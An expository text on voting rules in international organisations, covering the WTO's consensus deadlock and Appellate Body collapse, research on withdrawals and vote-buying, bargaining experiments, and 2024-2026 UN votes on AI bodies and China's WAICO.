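Governments that could no longer block a bad ruling wanted somewhere to appeal, so they created the Appellate Body. It has seven judges who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each case. Member governments appoint the judges by ordinary consensus. Reverse consensus would have been awkward for appointments because it makes one outcome automatic, and there is no automatic choice among several candidates. Governments also wanted a say in who would judge them. But ordinary consensus let any one country stop the system by refusing to replace judges as their terms ended.

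### The end of appeals

The United States had opposed individual judges before 2017, when it began blocking all appointments. It complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own past rulings as binding and limited American duties on cheap imports in ways the treaty did not justify. The complaint about deadlines was correct, and other governments shared some of the other complaints, but the United States did not accept the compromises they offered. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

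Van den Bossche writes that in April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 86th time that the WTO start choosing judges for its appeals court. The United States blocked the proposal again. The following spring, VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, still described dispute settlement as paralysed. Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the court, which has no judges. The ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending, so in practice the loser can block it, as under the GATT. Governments have made such appeals in about 30 cases.

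The EU, China and others set up an interim appeal arrangement in 2020. Its participants agree to take appeals to independent arbitrators and accept the result. They now include Japan, Brazil and Britain, and number more than 50 counting each EU country separately. The United States and India have stayed out, so the arrangement does not help in disputes with either.

The other members could try to appoint judges by vote. *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision-making*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, contrasts the preference for consensus with Article IX's provision for voting when consensus fails. Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body judge, thinks members should consider voting when someone abuses consensus on procedural matters, and he counts these appointments as procedural. A footnote to Article IX is a considerable legal obstacle, because it requires the body responsible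 for disputes to decide by consensus. A vote would also leave the United States facing judges whose authority it rejected.

Once governments get used to blocking decisions, they can also find a way around reverse consensus. In 2021 Venezuela asked for a panel on American trade restrictions. The United States could not legally refuse the request, so it objected to the meeting's agenda, and the meeting could not take place.

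### India and agreements among some members

Because it is so hard to agree on new rules for every member, groups of members have negotiated plurilateral agreements, which bind only those that join. In February 2024, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked the WTO to adopt one that would simplify procedures for foreign investors. India blocked the request, and South Africa and Türkiye later joined it in doing so.

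Van den Bossche stresses that the investment agreement would impose no obligation on India and would not harm its interests. India objects mainly that the members never agreed by consensus to hold these negotiations, and that they should first settle older subjects that matter to developing countries, such as agriculture. Naidu reports a further legal argument that the WTO can add only "trade agreements" this way.

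India has an interest in blocking the investment agreement, even if the agreement itself would do it no harm. If other governments can get the new rules they want without India, they have less reason to offer it anything on food subsidies, so India is holding out for concessions there. Its refusal hurts many much poorer and smaller countries that wanted the agreement and had no way to compensate India.

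A group of 66 members had a similar experience with an agreement on electronic commerce. In February and December 2025 they asked the WTO to adopt it, and failed both times. They have since gone ahead under interim arrangements outside the WTO's treaties, though with support from its staff and facilities. Naidu doubts that the WTO can provide this support without a decision by all its members, and notes that letting the group use the WTO's dispute system would require full consensus.

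### The Yaoundé conference

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 to deal with these and other disputes. They negotiated into the early hours of 30 March but left all the politically sensitive questions open, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Ends Without Breakthrough on Core Issues* (2026). They agreed to continue negotiating on fishing subsidies and adopted two decisions that members had already approved in Geneva to help small and developing economies.

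The most concrete result, which required no vote, was the end of members' promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. They had renewed it repeatedly since 1998. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to make the promise permanent or at least extend it for a long time, while Brazil would accept only about two years. They could not agree, so it expired, much as the UN's mandate in Western Sahara did later that year.

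Accounts differ on who was to blame. Goh (2026), writing for a network critical of free-trade policies, faults the United States in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) emphasises progress in *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* and calls a joint declaration on the investment agreement a significant step. But only the agreement's supporters made that declaration, and India's consent was still needed. The ministers sent a draft declaration on WTO reform back to Geneva, where talks would continue.

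### Proposals to change consensus

Members had argued at length about the consensus rule in May 2024. Singapore, Costa Rica and seven others proposed that governments use consensus responsibly, by considering the interests of the whole system and being ready to compromise. A large group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries replied that the treaty does not qualify consensus with words like "responsible", and called the principle "non-negotiable". Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States supported "responsible tolerance" on procedural questions while it was blocking the appointment of judges.

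The proposals have since become more specific. Naidu, of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, compares the ones members had made by July 2026.

- Argentina would admit a plurilateral agreement once enough of the relevant countries had joined. An objector would have to show in writing that a vital national interest was at stake.
- Australia would keep full consensus for fundamental decisions and let procedural ones pass without sustained opposition. It also argues that members can already vote under the existing treaty.
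- Switzerland suggests an understanding that members will not block an agreement that does not bind them or affect their interests.
- The United States would let groups run agreements outside the WTO for a fixed period before bringing them in.
- India, the African countries and the least developed countries want to keep the present rule.

Several of these proposals raise the problem of who would judge an objection. India would say that the investment agreement affects its interests by weakening its bargaining position. The Swiss and Argentine proposals would change little if India could decide this for itself, and would replace consensus with voting if other members could overrule it.

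Australia's reading of the treaty is convincing for ordinary decisions, since Article IX says that members vote when consensus fails. The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reply that decades of practice have made consensus the real rule. But even on Australia's reading, a vote could not add a plurilateral agreement, because the treaty allows such additions "exclusively by consensus". Two thirds of the members could propose changing those words, but the change would take effect only after every member, including India, accepted it.

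Those who want to relax consensus also have different reasons for objecting to voting. The United States has proposed a binding interpretation that would let each government decide for itself when national security justifies breaking trade rules. Members could adopt it with 125 votes, so the United States would be relying on a vote, even though it has done more than any other member to show how powerful a single objection can be in the organisation.

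### Why governments kept joining

The WTO has admitted 38 members since its founding, on top of the 128 that belonged to the GATT at the end of 1994, but it has adopted very few new global agreements in that time. The terms on which small states join make it doubtful that they value consensus so much that they do not mind the delays.

An applicant must negotiate with every member that wants to discuss its tariffs, and any of them can delay its entry. China's negotiations took 15 years and Vanuatu's took 17. Newcomers generally have to promise lower tariff ceilings than founding members with similar incomes. They face other countries' vetoes for years before they get their own, so they presumably want more from membership than a veto.

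For most applicants, the benefit of joining the World Trade Organization is secure access to markets. China's exports already faced normal American tariffs before it joined in December 2001, but Congress could vote each year to end this treatment. Membership let China's exporters plan without that risk. Applicants in the 1990s and 2000s could reasonably expect such protection to last, although later American tariffs showed that it did not.

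The accession process also helps explain why admissions continued while other decisions stalled. An applicant can win over each possible objector by lowering a tariff that matters to it. Supporters of a new global rule have to satisfy 166 governments at once, and no single government will make the concessions needed to win over the rest. The stalemate also leaves the older rules in place, so members keep the tariff limits they joined for.

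But membership growth has slowed considerably. Thirty-six of the 38 had joined by 2016, and only Comoros and Timor-Leste have joined since, both in 2024. This is partly because few countries remain outside. The collapse of appeals and the return of high American tariffs may also have made membership less attractive, but accession takes so long that any effect would take years to show in the figures.

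No member has left the WTO, although any can do so on six months' notice. The United States can block what it dislikes, but that does not seem to fully explain why it stays. The House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Both votes took place while the WTO's appeal judges were still working and often ruled against the United States.

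## Studies of joining, leaving and payments for votes, 1980 to 2026

The United States has stayed in the World Trade Organization, where it can block almost anything, and in the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a majority can outvote it. A few famous organisations can't show how much the voting rule affects whether countries stay, so researchers have also compared hundreds of organisations and studied what governments spend to win other governments' votes.

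### Which organisations use which rule

Blake and Payton, two political scientists, looked for the founding rules of 334 organisations that states created between 1944 and 2005 and found them for 266. Forethought puts the split at roughly 45% majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

For each organisation, they recorded the original rule for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest body, which is usually the one where every member sits. "Majority" covers any rule from a simple majority to three quarters, as long as each state has one vote. This makes very different organisations comparable, but it leaves out a lot, including smaller councils and therefore the Security Council's veto and the reserved seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The World Trade Organization counts as a majority body, although in practice it decides by consensus.

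An organisation's purpose is the best predictor of its voting rule. Blake and Payton estimate that being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 percentage points. Being a commodity organisation, such as one for grain producers and buyers, raises it by 30 points, while having a great power among the founders raises it by only 8. So great powers mostly get extra votes where they bring money or a large share of a market. Security organisations are 48 points more likely to require unanimity.

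The estimated chance that an organization has a unanimity rule also falls as the number of founders rises, from about a half with five founders to a quarter with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. The League of Nations, which had 42 founders and a unanimity rule, was unusual by that estimate.

None of this shows that a particular rule attracts members, because founders choose rules with likely members in mind. In 1974 a group of mostly developing countries set up the International Bauxite Association to coordinate sales of bauxite, the main aluminium ore. Australia, a very large producer and the only rich country among them, wanted unanimity so that the others could not outvote it. The others agreed in order to get Australia in, although in the data it looks as if an existing unanimity rule attracted a major producer.

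The same problem affects the evidence on exit clauses, which a small state might accept instead of a veto. Daßler and colleagues extended the data to 2014 and counted the founding treaties that contain an exit clause.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted | 48 | 37 | 77% |

After adjusting for subject, size and differences in members' power, they still find that exit clauses are 26 percentage points more common under majority voting than under unanimity, and 34 points more common under weighted voting. This fits the idea that states without a veto ask for a way out. But a state can sometimes leave without an exit clause. The World Health Organization's constitution has none, and the United States left by relying on a right to withdraw that Congress had reserved when the country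 joined in 1948.

It is harder to measure how well the rules work once a body exists. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people who work at international organisations. According to Forethought's summary, respondents rated their organisation's ability to solve problems lower where it decided by consensus, and higher where it had an independent secretariat or a regional membership. This is only weak evidence against consensus, because the ratings are insiders' opinions and governments may well choose consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve.

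### Why outvoted members comply

When sovereign states decide by majority vote, usually nobody can force the losers to carry out the decision. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, built a model of this problem that explains why unanimity is so common.

In the model, a group of states faces one proposal after another. A proposal works only if every member carries it out, just as a common tariff fails if one member charges less. Some states gain from each proposal and others lose. When they choose the voting rule, none of them knows whether it will gain or lose, so they all want the rule with the highest average gain. If a court could enforce the decisions, the best rule would usually be some kind of majority, because unanimity blocks proposals that help most members a lot and hurt a few.

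Without a court, an outvoted state has to decide whether to go along. If it refuses, it avoids a loss today, which we can call $L$. But the other members then stop cooperating, and it gives up everything it would have gained later. It complies only if

$$L \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U(q)$$

Here $U(q)$ is the average gain per member from each future decision under voting rule $q$. $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values the next decision relative to the current one, and the fraction adds up all future decisions. Unanimity doesn't have to meet this condition, because under it no state has to do something it voted against.

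Suppose there are three states, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think. A supporter gains 3 and an opponent loses 4. With two supporters the group gains 6 − 4 = 2, so it is best to let two states outvote the third. All three support one proposal in eight, for a total gain of 9, and exactly two support three in eight, for a total gain of 2. The average gain per member is

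$$U = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{8}\times 9 + \frac{3}{8}\times 2\right) = 0.625$$

The outvoted state saves 4 by refusing, so it complies only if $\delta$ is at least 0.865. A government that values the next decision at 90% of the current one will comply, but one that values it at 80% won't. At 80%, the three states do best with unanimity, even though their average gain falls to 0.375. In a larger group, raising the threshold to a level short of unanimity would not help, because an outvoted state would lose just as much by complying and would expect to gain less from future decisions.

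A government's $\delta$ is low if it is impatient, if it expects to lose office soon, or if the body rarely makes decisions. An organisation that makes decisions often and has stable member governments can therefore sustain majority voting more easily than one that meets every few years.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting is easier to sustain when states usually agree, because a state that occasionally loses a vote would give up more by wrecking the arrangement. If the three states in the example all took the same side seven times out of ten, instead of one time in four, the average gain would rise to 1.15 and the necessary $\delta$ would fall to about 0.78. Compensating the losers also helps, but only as far as the winners are willing to pay after the vote. High stakes make majority voting harder to sustain, so a body may sensibly use it for technical questions and require unanimity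 for sensitive ones, as the European Union does.

The model also predicts that a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority voting but never the reverse. The GATT's members did roughly the opposite, gradually moving from majority votes to consensus as their number grew. That prediction assumes constant stakes, however, whereas the stakes in trade rose as the rules became harder to escape. The move to consensus therefore contradicts the prediction about growth but fits the model's prediction about stakes.

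A more serious limitation when applying the model to great powers and small states is that its members are all alike, so each expects to win as often as the others. A state that expects to lose most votes has a much lower $U$, and may have no reason to comply however patient it is. Real states can also punish each other selectively, as Japan and South Korea did when they blocked new flights by Thai airlines. A small state may comply with a decision it hates because a large one can punish it, and majority voting then survives even if the small state doesn't value the organisation at all.

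### Which states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals by governments from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, using mostly news reports, in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* That is three or four withdrawals a year across more than 500 organisations, and the rate has not been rising. About half of the states that left later came back.

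They describe leaving as a bargaining tactic that states use when argument inside the organisation has failed. States are most likely to use it when their policies have moved away from the other members' or their power is declining. A rising power can wait, because its bargaining position will be stronger later. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The United States won better rates, mainly for parcels from China, and stayed.

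Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. For regional organisations alone, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats and over 50 actual exits since 1945. The counts of threats and exits aren't strictly comparable, since a state can leave without threatening to first, but they are a reason not to treat every threat as a bluff.

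Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than to leave others. This is some evidence against the idea that states leave because other members' decisions bind them. But the states that most dislike being bound may never have joined those organisations, in which case the members would object less to being bound than governments in general do.

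One departure doesn't usually lead to others, but it can when an important member leaves. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, had left by 2017. When a donor leaves, the remaining members have to make up the lost money or do less, which gives other donors a reason to leave.

The American withdrawals of 2026 allow a direct comparison of exits with voting rules. On 7 January President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. That number overstates the extent of the withdrawal because, as Jean Galbraith points out in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), most of the bodies are informal groups or offices inside the UN rather than organisations or treaties, and the order only instructed the government to start withdrawing. Some, such as the UN University, have no member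 states. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful were on the list.

The next table gives the voting rules of six of the better-known bodies listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

| Body | Usual voting rule | Can the United States block a decision alone? |
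|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Consensus | Usually |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Consensus | Usually |
| Commission for Environmental Cooperation, with Canada and Mexico | Consensus | Yes |
| International Renewable Energy Agency | Consensus, which takes at least three objections to break | No |
| UN Conference on Trade and Development | Majority, after bargaining between groups of states | No |
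| International Tropical Timber Organization | Consensus, or else weighted votes in separate chambers for producers and consumers | No |

Three of the six gave the United States something close to a veto. The order left it in the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, where it has one vote and no veto. A body's voting rule is therefore a poor predictor of whether the United States dropped it. Its subject is a better one, because many of the 66 deal with climate, development or women's rights, which the administration did not want to support under any voting rule.

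Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put more weight on influence. They note that the United States kept its Security Council veto and its large share of World Bank votes, and left smaller bodies where it had less influence. Both explanations can be partly right. A veto is most useful to a government that wants the organisation to exist but is worried about particular decisions. A government that rejects the organisation's whole purpose can use a veto to stop new decisions but not work already under way, and leaving also saves it the membership fee.

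### What a Security Council vote is worth

Small states can also gain from an organisation by selling their votes. The best-studied case is the UN Security Council. An elected member has very little formal voting power, but its vote can be worth paying for because the permanent members need some elected members' votes to pass anything, and because broad support makes a resolution look more legitimate.

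Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received while serving on the Council with the aid they received at other times. Their data on US aid cover 1946 to 2001. They found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and its aid from the UN rose by 8%.

The timing of the increase makes it unlikely that a seat simply drew attention to a poor country's needs, or that a country won both a seat and more aid because it was becoming more active in the world. Aid jumped in the year of the election, stayed high during the term and fell back almost as soon as it ended. Elected members cannot serve two terms in a row, so they leave on schedule whether or not they are still in favour. The increase was also larger in years when the Council had important business, which a country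 seeking election could hardly have predicted. Most of the extra UN money came through the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States had long had great influence.

Refusing could be expensive. Yemen voted against the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States cut its aid.

Later work suggests that the United States pays for votes, and that the seat alone earns a country little. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018) collected 36,460 individual votes on 2,524 proposed resolutions for *Buying Votes and International Organizations*. Elected members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger IMF loans, but those that voted against it received no such benefit. The pattern was similar for Britain and France, but not for Russia or China.

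Countries politically close to the United States tended to be paid in direct aid, and less friendly ones in IMF loans. Dreher and colleagues think this is because American voters dislike seeing their government reward an unfriendly regime, and an IMF loan hides their government's role. If so, the large American vote in the IMF helps to buy small states' votes in another organisation, and studying either organisation's voting rule on its own would miss the connection.

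A correlation between votes and loans leaves some doubt about which came first, since a government that depends on American help may vote with the United States without any bargain. The sharp timing that Kuziemko and Werker found makes deliberate payment the more likely explanation for at least part of the money.

Payments to elected members of the UN Security Council are well established, but it is less clear whether they help or harm the country as a whole. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, found that elected members' economies shrank by 3.5% relative to those of similar countries over the two years of service and the two that followed. They argued that easy money from abroad lets leaders, especially undemocratic ones, reward their supporters and neglect everyone else. Bashir and Lim (2013) objected that membership was associated with poor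 results even in countries whose aid had not risen. This is a strong objection to aid as the explanation, though those governments might have received loans or other favours instead.

### Recruiting members to the whaling commission

Elected Council members sell votes in a body they already belong to, whereas governments and campaigners recruited small states into the International Whaling Commission to get their votes.

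The International Whaling Commission has set catch limits for whales since the late 1940s. Any state can join, even if it has no coast and doesn't hunt whales. Each member has one vote, and changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. A member that objects in time can opt out of the change. Under these rules, votes are easy to add and can be very valuable, and a country with no whaling industry loses nothing by voting either way.

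Opponents of whaling were the first to recruit new members to the International Whaling Commission. Membership rose from under 20 in the late 1970s to nearly 40 in 1982. Several of the new members were small island states, and environmental campaigners reportedly helped some of them with fees and delegates. That year the commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, so two switched votes would have defeated it.

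Japan opted out at first, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. It still had the legal right to opt out, but the threatened loss of fishing access was too great for it to use that right. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially.

Japan then built up its own support among Caribbean, African and Pacific states, many of which received Japanese money for their fishing industries. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister resigned over his country's pro-whaling vote and said Dominica had acted under pressure from Japan. A senior Japanese fisheries official said publicly in 2001 that Japan used aid to win support, though the Japanese government denied buying votes. Some of these countries also had their own reasons to side with Japan, because they depend on the sea and dislike the idea that richer states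 can ban the hunting of a species. Suspicion of vote-buying led the commission in 2011 to require members to pay their fees by bank transfer from a government account.

In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a vote, by 33 to 32, on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The ban stayed in place because lifting it required three quarters of the votes, the same threshold that had nearly prevented the ban in 1982. Recruiting more members would not help either side much, since each could easily keep the roughly one quarter of the votes needed to block a change.

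In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow some commercial whaling again and make later changes possible by simple majority. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Three months later Japan announced that it would leave. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, which it had done under the commission's exception for research.

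Other members had left over catch limits before. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas record that the Netherlands did so twice, in 1959 and 1970, and returned both times. Iceland left in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan had stayed for more than 30 years after the vote it lost. The three-quarters rule made it hopeless to change the ban from inside, but leaving was attractive because Japan had whales near its own coast and could hunt them without anyone's permission.

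### Experiments on vetoes and participation

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that founders choose rules to suit likely members, because the experimenter assigns the rule. The subjects are usually university students who bargain over real money.

Kagel, Sung and Winter reported an experiment on vetoes in 2010. Committees of three divided a sum of money by majority vote, and in some committees one member could veto any division. Those committees took longer to agree and lost money as a result, because the sum shrank with each delay. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one, and veto holders did especially well when they could also make the proposal. The United States, Britain and France have both powers on the UN Security Council, where they hold vetoes and draft many of the resolutions.

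In 2015, Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in groups of three and seven. First proposals failed more often under unanimity and in the larger groups, partly because more people had to say yes. Many subjects also turned down any offer below an equal share, and under unanimity one such person was enough to stop a deal.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiations in which players can announce beforehand that they will reject anything below a certain amount, and the announcement may turn out to be binding. Under unanimity, wasteful conflict is always one possible result, because each player can gain by making a demand that the others have to meet, and the demands may add up to more than there is to share.

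Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl tested participation in 2009. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common fund. In one version, every token in the fund paid 0.4 to each of the four, so the group gained from contributions but each player did better by keeping the tokens. Before deciding, the players could join an institution that made its members contribute everything. Those who joined saw how many others had done so, then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against cancelled the institution.

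If nobody contributed, each of the four would earn 20. If all four joined, each would earn about 32. If only three joined, each of them would earn about 24, and the fourth would earn about 44 by staying out. Three purely self-interested people should therefore have gone ahead without the fourth, but groups of three mostly refused, and the institutions that did go ahead usually included everyone.

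The result helps explain why many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states, or certain named ones, have ratified them. Such a condition assures each state that it won't be bound while an important rival stays out, but it also lets the rival hold up the treaty. The students had 20 tokens each, so they don't represent a great power and a small state well. A great power can often get much of what it wants alone, while a small state may have to join even when the arrangement is plainly unfair to it.

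## How governments have voted on AI and which AI bodies they have joined, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, governments have voted on AI at the United Nations and signed two treaties about it. These votes and treaties are the first evidence of how states behave on AI rather than on aviation or trade. But they are weak evidence about voting rules, because none of the new AI bodies can yet order a government to do something it opposes.

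### The 118 states outside the main initiatives

In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, published a count of which states took part in seven leading AI initiatives. Its best-known finding, repeated in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), was that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. The seven included a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies, the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

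Only the G7 countries were in all seven initiatives, and no other country could have been, because one of the seven was the G7's own. The count also left out the UN's work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that every member of UNESCO, its education and science agency, adopted in 2021. Even so, China had joined only two of the seven, and most African states had joined none.

Most of these initiatives produced texts that a government could endorse or ignore, so nobody had outvoted the 118 states, and a fairer voting rule would have done little for them. In many cases the organisers hadn't invited them, and an invitation would have given them at least a chance to speak.

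### A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on what existing research has found about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in July 2026. Neither body deals with military AI.

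Magliveras, a professor of international law, concludes that the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It had done the same with an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills that July, and each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution. Military AI was more contentious, and in December 2024 Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against a resolution on it.

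### The vote on the panel's members

Agreement on civilian AI broke down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the AI panel's members. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them, which would normally have taken a few minutes. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

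The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone the technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so she was probably objecting to what it might lead to. If a UN body supplies the standard account of AI's risks, other governments can cite it when they regulate American companies.

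Ukraine supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not vote against that nominee without voting against the other 39.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), regretted that there had been a vote at all. Supporters of the panel wanted different things from it. Britain asked it to publish its working methods, including how it would handle disagreements among its members. China wanted it to treat capacity building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

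The American objection did not block the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. Under the consensus rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), it would have left the panel without members. The defeat did the United States little harm, since it can ignore whatever the panel writes. The United States also continued to take part in UN appointments, and at the same meeting the Assembly gave an American a seat on the UN's inspection unit without a vote.

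### The vote on Russia's draft

In November 2026 Russia presented a draft on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft endorses the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI might help development, and also covers support for the panel and the Dialogue.

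The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada told the committee, on behalf of Australia and New Zealand as well, that it objected mainly to the procedure. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against the draft.

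Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything. Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told the news agency RIA Novosti, in remarks carried by the state news outlet Vesti, that AI should not become a monopoly of select states or companies. He said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of a few countries and corporations. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and writing its rules.

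Mills goes further than the evidence supports in calling the vote a deep split over who has authority to make international AI rules. The draft would not have made any rules, and the EU, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had all welcomed the panel nine months earlier. Their stated objections were to the wording and the procedure, though Russia's authorship surely also made them less willing to support the draft.

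Zambia abstained because developing countries, especially the least developed, had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. An equal vote in the Assembly is worth less to a small state that can't afford to send experts to the meeting where the discussion happens. Some of the WTO's smallest members have the same problem in Geneva. Mexico voted in favour, but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

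The voting rule mattered much more in November than in February. UN committees count only votes for and against, so Russia needed a majority of those 136 votes and got 58%.

| Rule | Panel members, 117 to 2 | Russia's draft, 79 to 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Passes | Fails, 12 votes short |
| Majority of all 193 members | Passes | Fails, 18 votes short |
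| Two thirds of all 193 members | Fails, 12 votes short | Fails, 50 votes short |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |

The draft would have lost if 23 of the 47 abstainers had voted against it. Many may have abstained because the result would not be binding, so the count is a poor guide to how they would vote on binding obligations. The full Assembly normally considers the Second Committee's texts in the second half of December and usually confirms them, since the same governments sit in both.

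### The rules of China's AI organisation

China has founded an AI organisation outside the UN system, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). WAICO, which has no role in military AI, will train people, encourage open-source development, help members align their AI rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it.

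Magliveras describes the main rules.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides | A Council of all members |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members |
| Decisions | Consensus, or two thirds of those present and voting if every effort at consensus fails |
| Taking effect | Three ratifications |
| Joining | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| Leaving | Written notice of at least a year |
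| Annual contributions | Based on each member's class in the Universal Postal Union |

With 29 members, the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is right only if at least one of the 20 abstains, because abstainers do not normally count as voting. He also warns that with three members, a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That would also require an abstention, because two members would form a quorum and, if both voted, both would have to agree.

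| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that every member present votes. On that assumption, if 12 of the 38 members stayed away, 18 could take a decision for all 38. A government that wants to protect itself has to attend, and attending costs money, which is the problem described earlier for Zambia.

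China gave itself neither a veto nor extra votes in WAICO, so it has less formal power there than the United States has in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or than China has in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It probably doesn't need more, because it will host the headquarters and supply much of the technology that other members want. Losing a vote would also do it little harm, since WAICO's listed functions include no inspections or penalties.

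A small state's objection has some influence while the Council is seeking consensus. But the other members can vote if consensus fails, so the objector needs about a third of the voters on its side to stop a proposal. Nobody knows yet whether WAICO's members will be as reluctant to vote as the WTO's have been.

A WAICO member's financial contribution does not determine its voting power. Contributions follow the postal union's system, which sorts members into ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras is unsure why the founders chose this model. One likely reason is that governments already have a class in the postal union, so they can avoid arguing over how much each should pay.

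WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and earn revenue from its projects. If most of the budget comes from China or Chinese companies, the equal votes will matter less. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help already depends on voluntary donors.

### Who has joined it

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names those eight, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories.

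| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
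| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

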